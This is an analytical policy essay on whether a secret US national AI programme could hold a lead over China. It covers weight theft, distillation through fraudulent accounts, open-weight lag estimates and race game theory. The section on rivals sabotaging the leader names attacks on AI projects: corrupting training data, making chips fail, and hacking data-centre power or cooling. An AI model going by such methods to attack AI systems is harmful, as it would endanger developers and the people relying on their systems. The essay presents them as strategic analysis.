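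*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States share a frontier project with allies and companies. The project would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot went well and gradually take in the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would be sought last. Access to advanced chips would encourage countries to join. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than one run by a technology company or a single state.

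One of his reasons has weakened since 2024. He expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, but investors have so far given several developers enough money to continue. Allies could still contribute things the United States lacks, such as ASML's lithography machines. The project might also admit researchers from member countries, which would ease the staff shortage that a citizens-only rule creates. It would still exclude researchers from China.

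Belfield says the institutions he proposes for an allied project may take years or decades to build, which makes them a poor answer for anyone who expects AGI by 2028. The American military would also have to share any lead with its allies, who might not agree to every use it wanted.

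## How rivals would respond and how long a lead would last

A government that got the most capable model by any of these routes would then have to stay ahead. Leads in AI have been much shorter than the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb, because rivals can copy much of the leader's work. Rivals that can't copy the work may try to stop it.

### How a lead is lost

Rivals can learn a lot from published research. American developers published many of the ideas behind today's language models, including the transformer, the design nearly all of them use. According to the Modern War Institute essay, researchers posted nearly 45,000 AI papers to the main preprint server in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. Frontier developers publish less than they used to, so rivals probably learn less about the newest methods than one would expect from these numbers.

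Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them, but China depends on such moves less than it once did. From 2019 to 2022, the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited on the paper for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. Stopping people from leaving an American project would not affect researchers like these.

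A rival that stole a model's weights could skip training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The rival would still need chips to run the model, and it would soon fall behind unless it also learned how to build the next one.

Distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. The rival puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to reproduce its answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, reports that Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of sending Claude millions of requests from thousands of fraudulent accounts. He also cites a Stanford project that taught a model to follow instructions for $600, whereas training Meta's Llama had cost $82,000. That comparison overstates the savings,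 because the Stanford team started with a finished Llama model and paid only for the last step.

Elbaum thinks distillation very likely explains a significant part of China's progress, because China has only about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power while the United States has about three-quarters. He concedes distillation's exact contribution would be hard to measure.

Developers also give some models away, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models.

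### The open-weight lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures this with an index that combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

The lag is longer for some skills, including hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent figures.

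| Ability tested | Open-weight lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General, earlier estimate | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General, since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, most of 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely in a skill that armed forces want. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though it set a new record for open-weight models.

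The lag was once much longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed its closed one.

These estimates start from public release, so they understate the lead of a developer that holds a model back. If an open-weight model had matched Mythos four months after its release, Anthropic would have had the capability for about eight months, including the time it withheld Mythos, before anyone could download an equivalent model.

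For the Pentagon, however, the fielding lag shortens the lead. If a model reached military users 30 days after release, they would have it for about 90 days before an open-weight equivalent appeared. If fielding took 203 days, as it did for ChatGPT, the equivalent would already have been available for almost three months.

### What a secret programme could lengthen

A rough formula shows how much a state might extend a lead. Let *R* be the leader's training compute times its algorithmic efficiency, divided by the same product for the rival. Let *g* be the factor by which the rival's product grows each year. The rival matches the leader's present model after

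*T* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

Suppose the leading American project has five times the compute of the leading Chinese one, roughly the ratio between the two countries' totals, and both use equally good methods, so *R* is 5. If the rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its efficiency threefold, *g* is 2.5 × 3, or 7.5. Pooling the five American developers' chips would give a state project 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, which would raise *R* to 17.5. Secrecy might also slow the rival's efficiency gains, say from threefold to twofold a year, which would lower *g* to 5.

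| Leader's advantage | Methods spread freely | Secrecy slows the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 months | 12 months |
| 17.5 times, after pooling | 17 months | 21 months |

Pooling adds more time than secrecy does, but China could pool its own companies' chips in response, which would cancel much of the gain. The estimates also assume that the rival works alone. Distillation may be one reason the lags Epoch AI measures are shorter than these estimates.

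A secret programme could stop publishing its research, withhold its weights, keep outsiders from querying its models and make it harder for staff to leave. It couldn't stop researchers elsewhere from discovering the same methods, and it would struggle to hide its data centres. It also couldn't be sure of keeping spies out, and a rival that stole the weights could close a 21-month gap in a day.

### The Manhattan Trap

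Some critics think a secret race would be dangerous even if it worked. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' own assumptions:

1. A state needs to win a race to superintelligence only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and its rivals know this.
2. Rivals who knew it would see the project as a threat to their survival, and might attack before it finished.
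3. An advantage that large would require a very rapid jump in ability, which is when people are most likely to lose control of an AI system.
4. Whoever controlled the system could also overpower the rest of their own country.
5. **Thus:** the reasons to race are also reasons not to.

The third premise depends on what "decisive" means. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, so no one would gain a decisive advantage. The winner would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear weapons, or the rival could still deter it.

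Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might avoid an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres make that unlikely. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't keep pace by spying have more reason to attack.

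The argument is strong against a race for military dominance through superintelligence. It is much weaker against a programme that only gets existing models to soldiers sooner, because such a programme wouldn't threaten any rival's survival.

Katzke and Futerman believe states can avoid the race because each would rather hold back if the other did. In their illustration, which uses invented payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so inspectors wouldn't need to be certain that the rival was complying.

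That result depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. Advocates of a crash programme tend to believe this is the real situation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies when leaders would choose to pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of its game, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it always wins, and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* to it, where *C* is how bad its leaders think a catastrophe would be relative to the prize. If one state pauses,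 the other therefore does better by racing unless its *C* is above about 2.3.

Even with a higher *C*, each state would have to trust the other to pause, because a state that paused alone would lose the race and still face the risk from its rival's system. In the full model, the pressure to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly equal, as they would be if American and Chinese developers are only months apart.

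### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals would stop a project before it could dominate them. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state that controlled superintelligence alone could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it could destroy them.
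2. Rivals would accept neither risk.
3. They could disable an AI project fairly easily.
4. **Thus:** they would sabotage any serious bid for dominance, and a state that expected this would have good reason not to try.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An attacker would begin by spying. Next, insiders or hackers might corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons, so the team might never realise that someone had interfered. If that didn't work, the attacker could openly hack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

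Their historical examples weaken the second and third premises. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges but didn't end its enrichment programme. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Sabotage may only delay a project, and leaders may decide an attack is too dangerous even when the stakes are very high.

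Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looks harmless. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and his colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

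The threat also depends on whether rivals can see what a project is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let foreign governments in. Aschenbrenner's secured site would be designed to keep both out. If it succeeded, rivals would have to guess how far along the project was and might misjudge it.

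Hendrycks and his colleagues describe the largest companies' efforts as AI Manhattan Projects already under way. If they are right, China would have much the same reason to sabotage OpenAI as it would to sabotage an American state laboratory. A declared race for dominance would cause more alarm than the companies' efforts do, though, and putting most of the chips in one place would make them easier to hit.

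### Rivals who race anyway

Supporters of a crash programme can reply that American restraint is useless if China is racing. Rendall and colleagues think it isn't clear that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying for an AI race comes from American technology companies. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and China's secret effort to copy chipmaking machines shows that it will run a crash programme when it sees a need. An openly declared American race could persuade China to start another crash programme.

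Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead partly so that it can give up some of that lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and his colleagues object that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. The companies' slowdowns in 2026 show that a leader will sometimes give up time, though only weeks so far.

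### Whether a short lead could be enough

A four-month lead might still be decisive if AI sped up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. They think even a tenfold overall speed-up could fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

At that speed, a leader with a four-month head start would make 40 months of ordinary progress before its rival reached the same starting point. If the rival then sped up just as much, it would still be four months behind, but the gap in ability would be ten times as large as a four-month gap is today. Rendall and his colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, who expect a century of technological progress in a decade if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down.

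Armed forces would have to turn that progress into an advantage before the four months ended. They could use a new cyberweapon almost at once, because it is software. A missile defence able to stop a nuclear strike would need factories, tests and trained crews, and the rival would be developing countermeasures. A short lead is therefore more likely to be enough for a cyberattack than for lasting military dominance. Such a lead would also give the rival its strongest reason to attack or steal the model.

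### One project or several

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, compare a single American national project with lightly regulated private development.

| Risk | One national project | Several private developers |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | high | high |
| Terrorists or others misuse it | low | high |
| Great powers go to war | high | medium |
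| A harmful political order becomes permanent | high | medium |

These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher reject both options, wanting governments instead to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Still, the table shows why one project isn't simply safer than several. It could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models from spreading, but it would alarm other countries more and give a few people far more power.

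A single project would probably be faster at first, because it could pool chips and share discoveries that companies now hide from one another. It could also spend more time on safety. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of China. If it spends more than two months on safety, the American competitor overtakes it. A single project could spend almost nine months and still be ahead of China.

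But the merged project wouldn't have to use the time that way, and a government that had justified it as a race might find it hard to slow down. The project would also lose the variety of approaches that Thierer attributes to competition, and over several years that loss could delay it by more time than pooling had saved.

### The case for adoption over secrecy

Chessen and Martell, who was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, think the contest depends less on who invents the best model than on who uses AI best. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power comes mainly from spreading a technology through its economy.

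A country with a weaker model could gain more than its rival if more of its people use it. For example, if a model halves the time a task takes but only a tenth of an organisation's staff use it, the organisation saves 5% of the time it spends on that task. If a weaker model cuts the time by 30% and half the staff use it, the organisation saves 15%.

Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style programme would therefore be open and civilian. It would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. They fear that secrecy would destroy public trust, as they think it did for nuclear power, which lost support in the United States despite having killed only 11 people there in 70 years.

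An open programme would also help rivals, who could read its results and copy its methods. This would matter a great deal if the first country to build superintelligence could disarm the others, but little if AI is like electricity, which benefits whoever uses it well.

The Modern War Institute essay applies the adoption argument to armed forces, predicting that the side that fields new capabilities fastest will gain the advantage. Elbaum tries to combine openness with a head start. He would put Pentagon staff inside AI developers and pay the companies to give the military exclusive use of important models before release. Military users would then adapt the models with new data from the field. A 30-day exclusive period would add only a month to a four-month lead, so most of the benefit would have to come from adapting the models.

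### What evidence would settle the dispute

One way to test whether secrecy protects a lead is to compare how quickly rivals match withheld and released models. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, so if they match withheld models about as quickly as released ones, distillation explains little of their progress, and hiding a model would lengthen a lead only slightly.

If AI were already speeding up its own development enough to make short leads decisive, the gap in ability should grow even when the lag in months doesn't. Epoch AI's estimates show no sign of this so far. The gap went from 7 points with a three-month lag to 8 points with a four-month lag, which is slightly less per month of lag, although the figures are rounded.

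If China pooled its companies' chips, stopped them from releasing open-weight models and restricted its researchers' travel, the claim that it isn't racing would be much harder to defend. There will be less evidence of sabotage, because both attackers and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Developers could at least measure how quickly they detect deliberately corrupted training data and how long they take to recover.

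The Pentagon could test the adoption argument in an exercise by giving one brigade the newest model in an ordinary chat window and a similar brigade a year-old model connected to its maps, supply records and messages. If the second brigade planned faster and made fewer mistakes, connecting existing models to military systems would look like a better use of the next billion dollars than training a new one.
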